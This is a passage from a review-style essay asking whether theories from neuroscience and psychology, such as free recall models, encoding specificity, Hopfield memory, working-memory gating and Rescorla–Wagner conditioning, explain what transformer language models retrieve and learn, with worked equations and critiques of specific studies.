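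A satisfying explanation of a chip would resemble what computer science students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the contents of small stores called registers, for example by adding two values. The circuit that adds is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

In the best-known experiment, Jonas and Kording imitated brain lesion studies by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 that mattered to some games and not to others, including a few whose removal stopped only one game. Calling one of these few a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a researcher doing a lesion study might, would be badly misleading, because each transistor does a small job inside something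 like an adder, and the pattern would probably change with a different set of games.

The team also found a good deal of structure with the other analyses. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to features of an image. None of the five transistors shown as examples in the paper is directly related to that brightness. When the team averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Sorting the transistors by their wiring with an algorithm produced several "types", although the chip physically has only one.

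Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict another's. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Unlike the finding about the Donkey Kong transistors, these findings were correct, but they explain very little about how the chip decodes an instruction or adds two numbers.

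Sceptics see this as a poor track record. Methods that cannot explain a few thousand identical switches seem unlikely to explain billions of weights, so *Trading places* advises researchers to be cautious about using neuroscience's tools on AI.

However, the experiment also counts against much direct study of language models, so sceptics can't avoid the problems it exposes just by ignoring neuroscience. Disabling attention heads is a lesion study, and labelling a neuron by the inputs that excite it is a tuning study. *Trading places* notes that machine-learning researchers often reinvent neuroscience's tools unintentionally. It describes similar failures in artificial networks, where an intervention can tie a function to the wrong part of a network, and a simplified summary of a model's activity can fit the training data but fail on new data.

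Jonas and Kording give the best reply themselves. They describe their study as a check on the "naïve use" of these methods, and they think the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone had a way to hypothesise it. Suppose an experimenter controls the chip's inputs and suspects that part of it adds in binary. The experimenter could then make the precise and surprising prediction that disabling the circuit that carries digits would leave 1 + 2 correct, since 01 + 10 needs no carry, but turn 1 + 1 into 0. The same damage during the start of Donkey Kong would show only that the game had failed.

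A theory of memory could do the same for attention. In the example of Anna, Anne and Boris, it implies that moving Anne's key away from the query should make the model less likely to give Anne's town when asked about Anna. An experimenter who starts from this hypothesis knows which part to change and what result to expect.

This reply has not been tested on the chip, because Jonas and Kording did not run a version of the study that started from a hypothesis. They also warn that if a system is not simple, guessing and testing may never arrive at the right model. Their study gives researchers a strong reason to start with hypotheses, but no particular reason to get them from neuroscience, since the idea of an adder comes from arithmetic and electronics.

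The chip may also be organized too neatly to stand in for a brain or a language model. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether a brain divides into a hierarchy of modules, as a processor does. Developers don't design such a hierarchy into a language model's weights, so the weights may contain no equivalent of the chip's adder.

### Differences between transformers and brains

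Even a correct theory of brains might not apply to transformers. Buonomano, who expects AI and neuroscience to keep diverging, gives a detailed list of differences. He is interested in where AI gets its ideas, but the same differences also affect whether brain theories can explain it.

Brains compute in continuous time, and loops of connections keep recent input active. A standard transformer has no such loops. It extends a sentence by processing the text again each time a token is added, so the text serves as its working memory. The cache of keys and values only saves the software from recomputing them. Buonomano notes that ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada without an external program. He also doubts that attention is biologically plausible. Most operations in neural networks multiply activities by connection strengths, but attention multiplies activities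 by other activities, which would be awkward for neurons to do.

Language models also learn differently from brains. They learn from text by backpropagation, without a body, spikes or sleep. Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020) describes the learning methods of most artificial networks as "mathematical tricks" that would be hard or impossible for living tissue to carry out. The historian of science Matthew Cobb objects to the historical link between artificial networks and the brain. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), he calls the framework of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, from which artificial neurons descend, "complete rubbish".

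As a model grows, it could keep getting better at predicting people without its internal processes becoming more like theirs. Serre and Pavlick (2025) note in *From Prediction to Understanding* that brains gained their capacities under the constraints of evolution and development, which don't apply to a model that grows by adding data and computing power.

Supporters of the memory view reply that a mathematical account of retrieval need not depend on what the system is made of. Kohonen's equation for key-value memory contains no terms for spikes or silicon, so any system that performs the operation will confuse items with similar keys. This follows from the mathematics, but finding out whether the keys in a particular trained model are similar enough to cause errors requires measurement.

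The reply works better for some theories than for others. An account of interference between similar keys still applies despite all the differences Buonomano describes. But some theories concern how activity settles over time or what the brain replays during sleep, and these processes have no obvious counterpart in a standard transformer. Backpropagation is also a bigger problem for theories of learning than for theories of retrieval, which describe the network after learning, regardless of how it learned.

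Some evidence suggests that very different systems can reach similar solutions. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah says that some low-level features in image models mirror findings from neuroscience, and that his team had found "multimodal neurons" of a kind previously seen only in humans. Serre and Pavlick cite research in which neural networks reproduced a trade-off between flexibility and retention that psychologists describe in people. These resemblances make it more plausible that one theory could cover both brains and neural networks, but they don't show what that theory would be, and Olah's examples come from vision, not language.

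But if the equations don't depend on biology, a sceptic can accept them without studying the brain. Hopfield was a physicist, and Ramsauer and colleagues derived attention from a version of his network without using data from brains. Neuroscience can still add experience of which theories of memory fail, and how, when researchers test them on real nervous systems.

### Which field has been helping the other

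Early computing drew on neuroscience. John von Neumann cited only one paper in his 1945 description of the digital computer's architecture, and it was by McCulloch and Pitts. Buonomano also credits neuroscience with several later ideas, including convolutional networks, which drew on the visual cortex. He recalls that a decade ago, networks with brain-like loops seemed the most promising approach to language, but the transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced them. He now thinks AI may have more to offer neuroscience than neuroscience has to offer AI.

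At a workshop in March 2024, Ankit Patel, who works in both neuroscience and engineering, said that building powerful AI no longer takes insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power (National Academies, *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience*, 2024). He wanted funders to be sceptical of neuroscientists who promise to advance AI. In support, he cited "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems tends to limit them in the long run, and that methods that make use of more computation tend to win.

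Vision research offers an example of AI helping neuroscience. At the same workshop, the neuroscientist James DiCarlo said that decades of anatomy had mapped the connections between areas of the monkey's visual system without explaining how those areas process an image. From about 2013, his group used AI tools to build models that could recognise objects, and he considers the resulting models the best current hypotheses about that part of the brain.

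In a more recent example, Benjamin Cowley and collaborators trained large models to predict the responses of neurons in the macaque visual cortex, then shrank the models to about a thousandth of their size (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 2026). The small models were simple enough to examine, and the researchers used them to identify a group of neurons that respond to dots. Without shrinking the models, they would have replaced one black box with another, which Serre and Pavlick warn against.

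On balance, the sceptics seem right about recent language models, whose main advances since 2017 owe little to new findings about the brain. However, Zador and colleagues maintain that neuroscience has long been an important driver of progress in AI. A citation analysis, The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), found the connection "real and gaining momentum". The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page calls the connection "narrow and tool-heavy", and lists a commentary arguing that citations may underestimate neuroscience's influence because people also carried ideas between the fields.

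That history and Sutton's essay are both about capability, though, and a theory can explain a machine without helping anyone build a better one. The bitter lesson is a serious problem for people who want to replace transformers with more readable, brain-like models, but much less of one for people who want to use theories of memory to explain existing models. Replacements have to compete with whatever models scaling produces, and the sparse models of Gao and colleagues already take far more compute to train and run than ordinary ones, even though they include no biological features.

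Patel accepts this distinction. In the same talk he said that understanding how simple networks learn would someday let scientists build algorithms that explain an AI system's decisions or trace its errors, and he thought neuroscientists could help fill that gap. He was less sure that small models would represent large ones well. His remarks are a forecast. The reply as a whole relies on the difference between building and explaining, and it has no example yet of a neuroscientific theory that has explained a large language model's output.

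Sceptics could also extend Sutton's lesson to interpretability. Sparse autoencoders need no theory of what the features should be, and such methods may improve with computing power faster than theories do. But the methods Sutton describes succeed without anyone having to understand what they have learned. An explanation has to make sense to a person, so someone must eventually put what the method finds into human concepts.

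## Whether theories of memory predict what trained language models retrieve

Sceptics can fairly ask for one theory from neuroscience or psychology that explains what a language model outputs. The best candidates are theories of memory, which several groups have applied to trained models since 2024. Most of these groups report that the theory matches the model's behaviour, but a theory with a few adjustable numbers can often reproduce a curve that somebody has already measured. In that case, it only redescribes the model. A theory adds something if it predicts a retrieval, or better, an error, that a person without the theory would not have expected.

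### Induction heads

Much of what a model retrieves from its prompt depends on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. In the prompt "light cat table water light cat", the words are unrelated, so nothing the model learned in training favours "table" as the next word. A model with induction heads still tends to predict "table", because it followed "cat" earlier in the prompt.

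One head can't do this alone, because the vector for "table" starts out with no information about what came before it. Two heads in different layers share the work:

1. At "table", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and copies in its identity. The vector there now carries "preceded by cat" as well as "table".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer sends out a query for "preceded by cat", which matches the key at "table".
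3. The later head returns the value at "table", which raises the probability of "table" as the next token.

Interpretability researchers call this K-composition, because the early head changes the later head's keys. In Q-composition, the early head changes the later head's query instead. At the second "cat", the early head finds the first "cat" and copies its position, two. The later head then retrieves the token at position three.

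Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, looked for such heads in GPT-2 small by showing it sequences of random tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, the clearest example, in layer 5, put most of its attention on the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. Its scores before the softmax were also higher for tokens near the earlier copy than for distant ones, and higher for tokens after it than for those before it. People show much the same pattern when they recall lists of words.

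### A theory of free recall

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then repeat as many as they can in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to go on to a word they studied close to it, and they move forwards through the list more often than backwards. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), an influential theory of human episodic memory, explains both habits by a mental context that drifts as each word arrives:

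new context = ρ · old context + β · contribution of the current word.

Here β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the context drifts, and ρ keeps the context vector's length constant. The memory links each word to the context from just before it.

With β = 0.7 and unrelated words, ρ is about 0.71. When "table" arrives, the context holds "cat" at a strength of 0.7 and "light" at 0.5. When "water" arrives, it holds "table" at 0.7, "cat" at 0.5 and "light" at 0.36. If a person then recalls "cat", "cat" returns to the context. The restored "cat" matches the contexts linked to "table" (0.7) and "water" (0.5) but not the one linked to "light", which came before "cat", so recall moves forwards. The person may also recover the context in which they studied "cat". It resembles the contexts of "light" and "table" equally, which is why people sometimes go backwards too.

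Li and colleagues showed how to rewrite CMR as a pair of attention heads that use Q-composition. One of CMR's memory matrices maps a word to the context in which it occurred, and the other maps a context to the word that came next. The correspondence is limited because CMR retrieves from these matrices without a softmax, and because its context changes one word at a time, whereas a transformer can compute position codes for the whole text at once.

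The team then fitted CMR to individual heads in 12 models, from GPT-2 and Pythia to Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. For each head, they adjusted four parameters to match CMR's curve as closely as possible to the head's average attention score at each distance from the earlier copy. The mean squared error for the 20 strongest induction heads was 0.11, against 1.0 for a bell curve also with four parameters. Heads that fitted well were often in the middle and later layers, and their β values fell in a range similar to people's.

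CMR describes the heads well but doesn't predict much about them, since the team fitted the four parameters to the same curves that they then scored. The forward preference can also be expected without any theory of memory, because a head that helps to predict the next token has to look at what came after the earlier copy of the current token. CMR also fitted a head that attends mainly to the earlier copy itself, which researchers would not normally call an induction head. Because CMR can fit heads with different functions, a good fit is less informative about any one of them.

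In a more demanding test, Li and colleagues removed the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best. They then measured how much the model still gained from context by comparing its loss at the 500th token of ordinary web text with its loss at the 50th. Most models gained less than when the team removed the same number of random heads. Li and colleagues warn that other properties of the removed heads could explain this result, and that the remaining heads may compensate for the missing ones. Random heads are also a weak comparison, because heads that fit CMR tend to be induction heads, which researchers already knew to matter. Removing the strongest induction heads, chosen without CMR, would have been a better control.

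### Cues at learning and cues at retrieval

In 1973, Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson proposed the encoding specificity principle, which says that how well people retrieve a memory depends on how much their current cues overlap with those present when they formed it. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) applied the principle to seven open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They interpret queries as carrying the cues, keys as indexing the memories and values as holding the content.

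Dinh and colleagues tested these roles on pairs of prompts that had the same length but different answers. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its keys, values or both with those from the other. When they replaced only the values, the models gave the other prompt's answer in 50% (OLMo 2) to 90% (Qwen 2.5) of cases. When they replaced both, every model did so every time. When they replaced only the keys, the models rarely gave the other prompt's answer, but they answered the original prompt correctly only 30% to 40% of the time. The researchers compare this last result to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, because the content is present but the search for it fails.

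When a model is given both the keys and the values from another prompt, everything it reads from earlier tokens comes from that prompt. Anyone who knows the attention formula would therefore expect the other prompt's answer, with little help from psychology. The results for keys and values separately are more interesting because they measure how separable content and search are in real models, but they don't distinguish encoding specificity from any other theory that separates the two.

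In another experiment, the team looked for the words that cue recall. They took passages from well-known books that each model could continue word for word, and listed 20 keywords per book. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the list for one model included "dormouse", "caterpillar" and "mushroom". They then set the keys of these words to zero in a few attention heads. In most models, this damaged recall of the passage more than zeroing the keys of the same number of random words did. In both Llama 2 models, the choice of words made almost no difference. After seeing this result, Dinh and colleagues suggested that the small vocabulary of those models explains it.

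Another method of choosing words, which picked "be", "had" and "might" for *Alice*, damaged recall even more, although it also made the text more repetitive. This seems to conflict with the idea that the models retrieve text using distinctive keywords. Setting a word's key to zero also doesn't fully remove its influence, because the softmax still gives the resulting score of zero some weight, possibly more than the word had before. The main limitation is that the experiment never varied what was present at learning, which is the distinctive part of the principle. A better test would train a model on a fact alongside an arbitrary word, then check whether that word retrieves the fact better than a word that is closely related to the fact but was absent when the model learned it.

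### Context that narrows the search

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, start from the observation that biological memory depends on the situation as well as the cue. They extend the modern Hopfield network with a gate for each memory. The context opens some gates before the query has settled on an answer, so the score of each memory is

score = match with the query + λ · match with the context,

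where λ sets the influence of the context. They prove that the network retrieves the right memory with a probability of at least 1 − ε if its score exceeds every rival's by

(1/β) · ln((1 − ε)(N − 1)/ε),

where N is the number of memories. For 10,001 memories, β = 1 and ε = 0.05, the required lead is about 12.2. If the query alone gives a lead of 8, the context has to supply the other 4.2.

The team tested a simplified version on Llama-3-8B. One task was labelling film reviews as positive or negative after seeing a few labelled examples. They treated the model's vocabulary as the stored memories. The query was the model's internal vector for a review without examples, and the context was the average change that examples made to that vector. They added the two, trying many layers and values of λ, and reached at most about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% when the model saw the examples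 in the normal way.

A single average vector captures most of what the examples contribute, which is useful when explaining an answer. But other researchers had already found, without using a theory of memory, that such vectors can steer a model. Choraria and colleagues' test left out the parts of the theory that go beyond simple addition, which are competition between similar memories and feedback from retrieval to the gates. The formula for the required lead isn't a forecast by itself, because it is true of any softmax, including the one that produces a language model's output probabilities. To make a forecast, the theory would have to give the lead before anyone measured it.

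### Gates in working memory

Some theories of the brain use "gate" in a different sense, to mean a mechanism that controls which items enter working memory and which are read out. The prefrontal cortex is thought to hold items at separate "addresses" while the basal ganglia operate the gates, which lets a person keep one goal in mind while working on another. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer would learn such gates by itself.

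The task had two registers. At each step the model received a register, a symbol and the instruction "store" or "ignore", and had to output whether the symbol matched the one last stored in that register. The tiny transformer had two layers of two heads each and no MLP layers. One trained model answered every test question correctly. In its second layer, steps marked "store" got 86.8% of the attention and steps marked "ignore" got 0.4%.

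The results of the interventions closely matched the theory. When the team changed "store" to "ignore" only in the keys for the relevant step, attention moved away from that step in every test case, as if an input gate had closed. When they changed the register only in the query, attention moved to the symbol in the other register, which corresponds to reading from a different address.

The retrained copies suggest that a network can do well on a task designed to require gates without having them. Of 20 new models, 5 reached perfect accuracy and the rest scored between 94% and 99.99%. The perfect ones tended to pass the gating tests sooner, and many of the others failed them, with scores as low as 49%. A theory of the brain therefore helped identify a difference between networks that was barely visible in their accuracy. It might not do so for a language model, because these networks were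 never trained on ordinary language. *Computational Principles Underlying Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the same group (LNCC Brown), describes continuing work on simple cognitive tasks.

### Two explanations of the same error

The most informative study of pretrained models, *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026), tests two competing theories using the N-back task. In this task, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. With N = 2 and the letters r, k, t, r, the correct answer for the last letter is "no match", because the letter two places back is k. The r three places back is a lure, which often leads people to answer "match" by mistake.

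Language models also mistake lures for matches. Gong tested 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. At N = 2, they typically answered "match" to 79% of lures one place off, but to only 4% of other non-matching letters.

The precision account holds that attention is too blurred to separate neighbouring positions, so the model reads the wrong letter. The Hopfield theory predicts the same blending when β is low. If this account is right, sharper attention should eliminate the errors. The interference account, which resembles a leading explanation of human errors, holds that attention finds the right item but the content of other items corrupts the decision. In that case, removing the other items' content should greatly reduce errors, while sharpening attention should have little effect.

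When the models missed a true match, the heads that mattered most for the task had usually attended to the right position, attending elsewhere on only 16% of misses at N = 2 and 8% at N = 4. On more than 90% of false alarms to lures, however, a neighbouring position, typically the lure's, got more attention. Gong argues that a head searching for the letter r should do this, and that the mistake is ignoring the letter's position. A probe on the models' activations separated true matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers barely separated them. This shows that the information was present, but not that the later layers could have used it.

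The interventions provide stronger evidence. Gong measured performance by sensitivity, which is 0 for guessing and had a median of 2.57 on the easiest version of the task. Sharpening the three most important heads raised sensitivity by a median of 0.05. Halving the component that identified the letters at all positions except the correct one raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In the largest model, this halving raised sensitivity at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

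The successful intervention acted on every layer and used knowledge of the right position, while the sharpening changed only three heads, so the comparison may be unfair. But Gong also changed the sharpness of all the heads together, and making attention sharper was the best setting in only 2 of 30 cases. The artificial task remains a weakness. Hua-Dong Xiong and co-workers had already found signs of interference, so the general direction of the result was not a surprise.

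Even so, the two theories made opposite predictions about what would repair the model, and one prediction was wrong. Comparing opposite predictions is a stricter test than fitting a curve. The result is also evidence that similar keys and blurred attention do not explain every confusion in a language model. In the example of Anna, Anne and Boris, the model might attend to Anna's entry correctly and still answer "Nice", because the content of Anne's entry reached the answer by another route.

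### Where models remember better than people

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give strong reasons to doubt that language models share the limits of human memory. Shared limits would let psychologists predict many of the models' errors from experiments on people. The paper examines how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. Up to a point, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. With recent powerful models the relationship has reversed, because these models assign high probability to words that surprise people.

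Oh and Linzen attribute this to two kinds of memory. Many readers don't know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, while a large model has probably encountered the fact in training and retained it. Models also have almost perfect access to the text in their context. When a passage repeats, models give its words probabilities close to one, but people predict the repeated words less well and read them more slowly than they would if they remembered the passage verbatim.

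Transformers also make far fewer subject-verb agreement errors from interference than people do. People often accept "The keys on the table is rusty", for example, because "table" interferes with "keys" as the subject. This difference between models and people is consistent with Gong's findings, because models train on vast numbers of examples of subject-verb agreement and very few of N-back. But researchers can't infer the amount of interference in a model from the amount in people, and have to measure it for each task.

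Results conflict on whether making the models more forgetful brings them closer to human readers. Oh and Linzen cite experiments in which restricting access to earlier words improved the match. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, found that fleeting memory helped their transformers learn language but made them worse at predicting reading times.

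Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, agree that a clear link between transformers and human memory is still missing, and try to supply one. They used NRGPT, a modified transformer whose computation roughly follows the slope of an energy, as in a Hopfield network. People slow down more at "called" in "The firemen that the residents called attacked the house" than in "The firemen that called the residents". How improbable the word is doesn't explain this, but the energy after NRGPT's fifth step was higher in the harder sentence. That energy also improved predictions of reading times in three datasets. The energy after the sixth step didn't show the effect and had the wrong sign in two of the three datasets, so the result depends on choosing the right step. The results are also about human reading and come from an unusual model, and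 they don't explain what ordinary language models output.

### Facts in the weights

The studies of N-back and free recall concern information in the prompt. The link between France and Paris has to come from the weights, and the MLP layers are the usual suspects. If an MLP layer has the input x and the non-linear function f, and k_i are the rows of its first matrix and v_i the columns of its second, the output is

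Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i.

This has the form of Kohonen's key-value memory, with f in place of the plain match. Each neuron has a key that determines when it becomes active and a value that it then adds to the residual stream.

Mor Geva and co-workers made this comparison in 2021. According to Dinh and colleagues, Geva's team found that the keys matched recurring patterns in text, and a year later that the values promoted recognisable concepts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and co-workers tried to locate single facts in GPT-2 XL. They disturbed a subject's name, such as "Space Needle", until the model lost the answer "Seattle", and then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name did much to recover the answer.

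They then edited one of these layers so that the key for "Space Needle" returned "Paris". The simplest edit of this kind adds

kᵀ (new value − old value) / (k · k)

to the memory matrix. The theory makes a useful forecast about side effects here. For any other key of the same length, the output changes in proportion to its similarity to k, so a fact whose key has a similarity of 0.8 receives 80% of the change. Researchers can measure the keys beforehand and list the facts at risk. Meng's team used a refined version of the edit that takes the other keys into account and so reduces this spillover.

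In 2023, Peter Hase and co-workers found that the strength of the tracing result in a layer barely predicted how well such an edit would work there. Edits often worked well in layers that the tracing had not singled out, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. The success of these edits had seemed to confirm that the facts were stored where the tracing had pointed, but it is weak evidence for that. A plausible reason is that every layer adds to the same running sum, the residual stream, so an edit in any of many layers can push the sum far enough towards "Paris" to change the answer, wherever the original information was stored.

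Later work has made it harder to assign a fact to a single place. Dinh and colleagues exchanged values on prompts from the collection that Meng's team had built to test edits, and changing what attention passed on was often enough to change the fact. Lv and colleagues had found an attention head that turned some countries into their capitals on its own. Choraria and colleagues shifted Llama-3-8B towards wrong answers to factual prompts by adding a context vector from false examples, without changing the weights.

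Dinh and colleagues also note that nobody yet knows how reliably a model can be made to forget. If most forgetting is a failure to retrieve a stored memory, as Gershman and colleagues argue, a model that no longer answers a question may still store the fact, and a better cue should bring it back. Anyone who claims to have erased a fact from a model should therefore have to test it with cues that were not used in the edit.

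### A forecast fixed in advance

To test a theory directly, researchers would have to publish its forecasts of a model's errors before running the model. They could write 2,000 prompts, each listing ten people and the towns where they live, with names similar enough that the model gives the wrong town about a fifth of the time. They would use a separate set of prompts to identify the relevant attention heads and set any adjustable parameters. They would then have to use the theory to assign a probability to every wrong town in each of the 2,000 prompts.

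The theory's forecast would be compared with a baseline forecast made without the theory. Yu and colleagues could partly predict, from word counts alone, which false capitals a model accepted, so the baseline should use word counts, the spelling of the names and their order in the prompt. It should also include a classifier trained on the same activations that the theory uses, since otherwise the theory might predict better only because it had more information. The fairest score is the probability that each forecast gave to the wrong town the model chose. Guessing at random among nine wrong towns would score 0.11. If the baseline averaged 0.30 and the theory 0.31, the theory would have added almost nothing, however closely its equations resembled attention.

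The same experiment should include an intervention, because two theories may predict the same errors for different reasons. If blurred attention causes the confusion, moving Anne's key away from the query should make the model answer "Nice" less often. If interference causes it, moving the key should have little effect until the researchers also remove the content of Anne's entry from the later computation. They should specify the expected size of both effects in advance, then repeat the test on a different model and a different kind of list without readjusting anything.

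## Whether theories of learning explain what language models learn

A language model gains lasting knowledge slowly during training, but it can also learn quickly from its prompt, though only temporarily. Theories of animal conditioning are mainly relevant to learning from a prompt, while theories of how children acquire concepts and how brains turn experiences into lasting knowledge are mainly relevant to training.

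### Learning within a prompt

Ordinary attention keeps a separate key and value for every token, so it doesn't need a rule for combining new information with old. Linear attention, which drops the softmax, does. Like Kohonen's memory, it adds everything it keeps from the text into one matrix, W, and returns W q for a query q. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, and each new token changes it by a Hebbian rule:

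new W = W + v kᵀ.

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s, in which a slowly trained network sets the quickly changing "fast weights" of another. BDH's synapses follow the same rule but also fade.

The Hebbian rule takes no account of what W already contains. Suppose a prompt says that Anna lives in Lyon and later that she has moved to Lille, and that both sentences produce the same key, of length 1. The memory will return the sum of the two cities' vectors. Schlag and colleagues replaced the rule with one that corrects errors, the delta rule:

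new W = W + η (v − W k) kᵀ.

Here W k is what the memory currently returns for the key, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If η is 1, the memory returns only Lille after the second sentence.

Psychologists arrived at the same equation by studying animals. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise. In their model, the association between a cue and an outcome changes in proportion to the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome predicted by all the cues present together. This is the delta rule, with keys as the cues, values as the outcomes and W as the associations.

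The Rescorla–Wagner model explains an effect called blocking. An animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. As an example, suppose two cues, A and B, have keys of length 1 at right angles to each other, the outcome has size 1, and η = 0.5. Under the delta rule, three trials with A alone raise A's prediction to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. When A and B then appear together, the error is only 0.125, so B's prediction rises by half of that, or 0.0625. Together the two cues now predict exactly 1, so B's prediction doesn't change in further trials.

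For a fair comparison, the Hebbian rule should also write at half strength. B then gains 0.5 on its first trial, whatever A already predicts. A's prediction reaches 1.5 after three trials and 2 after four, because the rule keeps adding even when the prediction is already too high.

#### Conditioning experiments on attention

Qiao, in *Attention as Conditioning*, matches the write rules of several architectures to models of animal learning:

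| Architecture | Learning model | Blocking expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear attention | Hebbian association | No |
| RetNet, gated linear attention | Hebbian association with a fading trace | No |
| DeltaNet | Rescorla–Wagner | Yes |
| Gated DeltaNet | Rescorla–Wagner with a fading trace | Yes |
| Softmax attention | No exact match | No |

Qiao measures blocking by how much the earlier training on A reduces what the animal or model learns about B. Under the delta rule, p trials with A alone should reduce learning about B by a fraction 1 − (1 − η)^p. In the example above, B gained 0.0625 after the earlier trials and would have gained 0.5 without them, a fractional reduction of 0.875, matching the formula. This result is algebraic, and Qiao separates such results from measurements on trained networks, where the other weights could have hidden or cancelled the effect.

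The trained networks had one or two layers and had learned to associate arbitrary pairs in a prompt, but had never seen a blocking experiment. In single-layer models, the reduction was 0.084 with the delta rule and 0.002 with the Hebbian rule. A second test paired B with another cue that predicted a different outcome, and gave 0.103 for the delta rule, 0.017 for the Hebbian rule and 0.014 for softmax attention. Cues therefore still competed after training only where the write rule corrects errors. The effect was much smaller than the delta rule's 0.942 with hand-set cues, and the first test could not detect it when the cues were dense random vectors. The ordering of the architectures is good evidence for the theory, but the theory did not predict the size of the effect in trained networks.

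Other tests examined extinction, in which a cue appears repeatedly without its outcome. The Hebbian rule cannot unlearn this way, because writing a value of zero leaves W unchanged. Under the delta rule with η = 0.5, each such trial halves the prediction. In trained single-layer models, extinction removed 96% of the response with the delta rule and none with the Hebbian rule.

In animals, an extinguished response often returns after a delay, which suggests that the original memory survived. Qiao looked for this recovery in 60 trained models and found almost none; the largest average rise in any setting was 0.29% of the original response. An early test seemed to show an 8% recovery, but it disappeared when Qiao controlled for the models' general bias towards the outcome and for text positions absent from training. The models behaved like the equations rather than the animals, so evidence about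 animals can't replace tests on models.

These rules could help explain a model's answer. Suppose a support log contains three statements that error E17 requires a restart, followed by one that E17 and E22 together require a restart. A delta-rule memory would link E22 to restarting only weakly. Deleting the first three statements should strengthen that link under the delta rule but leave it unchanged under the Hebbian rule. In a full language model, the answer could also come through other layers, so the prediction would need testing there.

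Most deployed language models use softmax attention, which has no exact match in the table. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) shows that several newer architectures, including Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, can be written as fast-weight rules. Some of these architectures are used in released models. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Next, for example, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and softmax attention in the fourth. Conditioning theory might explain part of what such a hybrid retains from a prompt, but Qiao's experiments did not include one.

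### The order of learning during training

The theory of conditioning does not explain how training makes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values useful. The most developed theory of that process comes from research on children. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals and plants, before finer ones, and long periods of little change can end in abrupt reorganisation. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives this pattern from a network simple enough to solve exactly.

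The network has two weight matrices and no non-linear step, so its output is W₂W₁x. The input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output lists the item's properties, such as being able to fly. Saxe and colleagues split the table of items and properties into regularities, each linking a group of items to properties that tend to occur together. A regularity's strength, s, reflects how much of the table it accounts for. The difference between animals and plants is stronger than the difference between birds and fish because it involves more items.

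If training starts from small random weights, the network's version of a regularity grows as

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is its initial strength and τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Setting a to half of s gives the time at which the network has half-learned the regularity:

t = (τ / 2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.01, the network learns half of a regularity of strength 4 after about 0.75 time constants, and half of one of strength 1 after about 2.3. After one time constant, it has learned 88% of the stronger regularity and 7% of the weaker one.

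The order in which the network learns regularities depends on its having two layers. The change in each matrix is proportional to the other matrix. Learning is therefore slow while both are small and speeds up as they grow, which happens sooner for strong regularities. A network with one matrix would approach every regularity at the same relative rate and learn half of each after about 0.7 time constants.

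The theory also predicts particular mistakes. A network that can tell animals from plants but not birds from fish treats a canary and a salmon alike, so its output partly indicates that the canary can swim. It should stop making this mistake fairly suddenly, when it learns the finer distinction.

### What carries over to language models

Unlike the networks Saxe and colleagues analysed, a language model is non-linear, minimises a different error and receives no list of properties. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) partly extends their theory to language models by replacing the table of items and properties with one showing which words ever follow each context in the training text. If training can adjust every context's vector freely and minimises squared error, learning follows the equations of Saxe and colleagues, and the model learns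 the strongest distinctions first.

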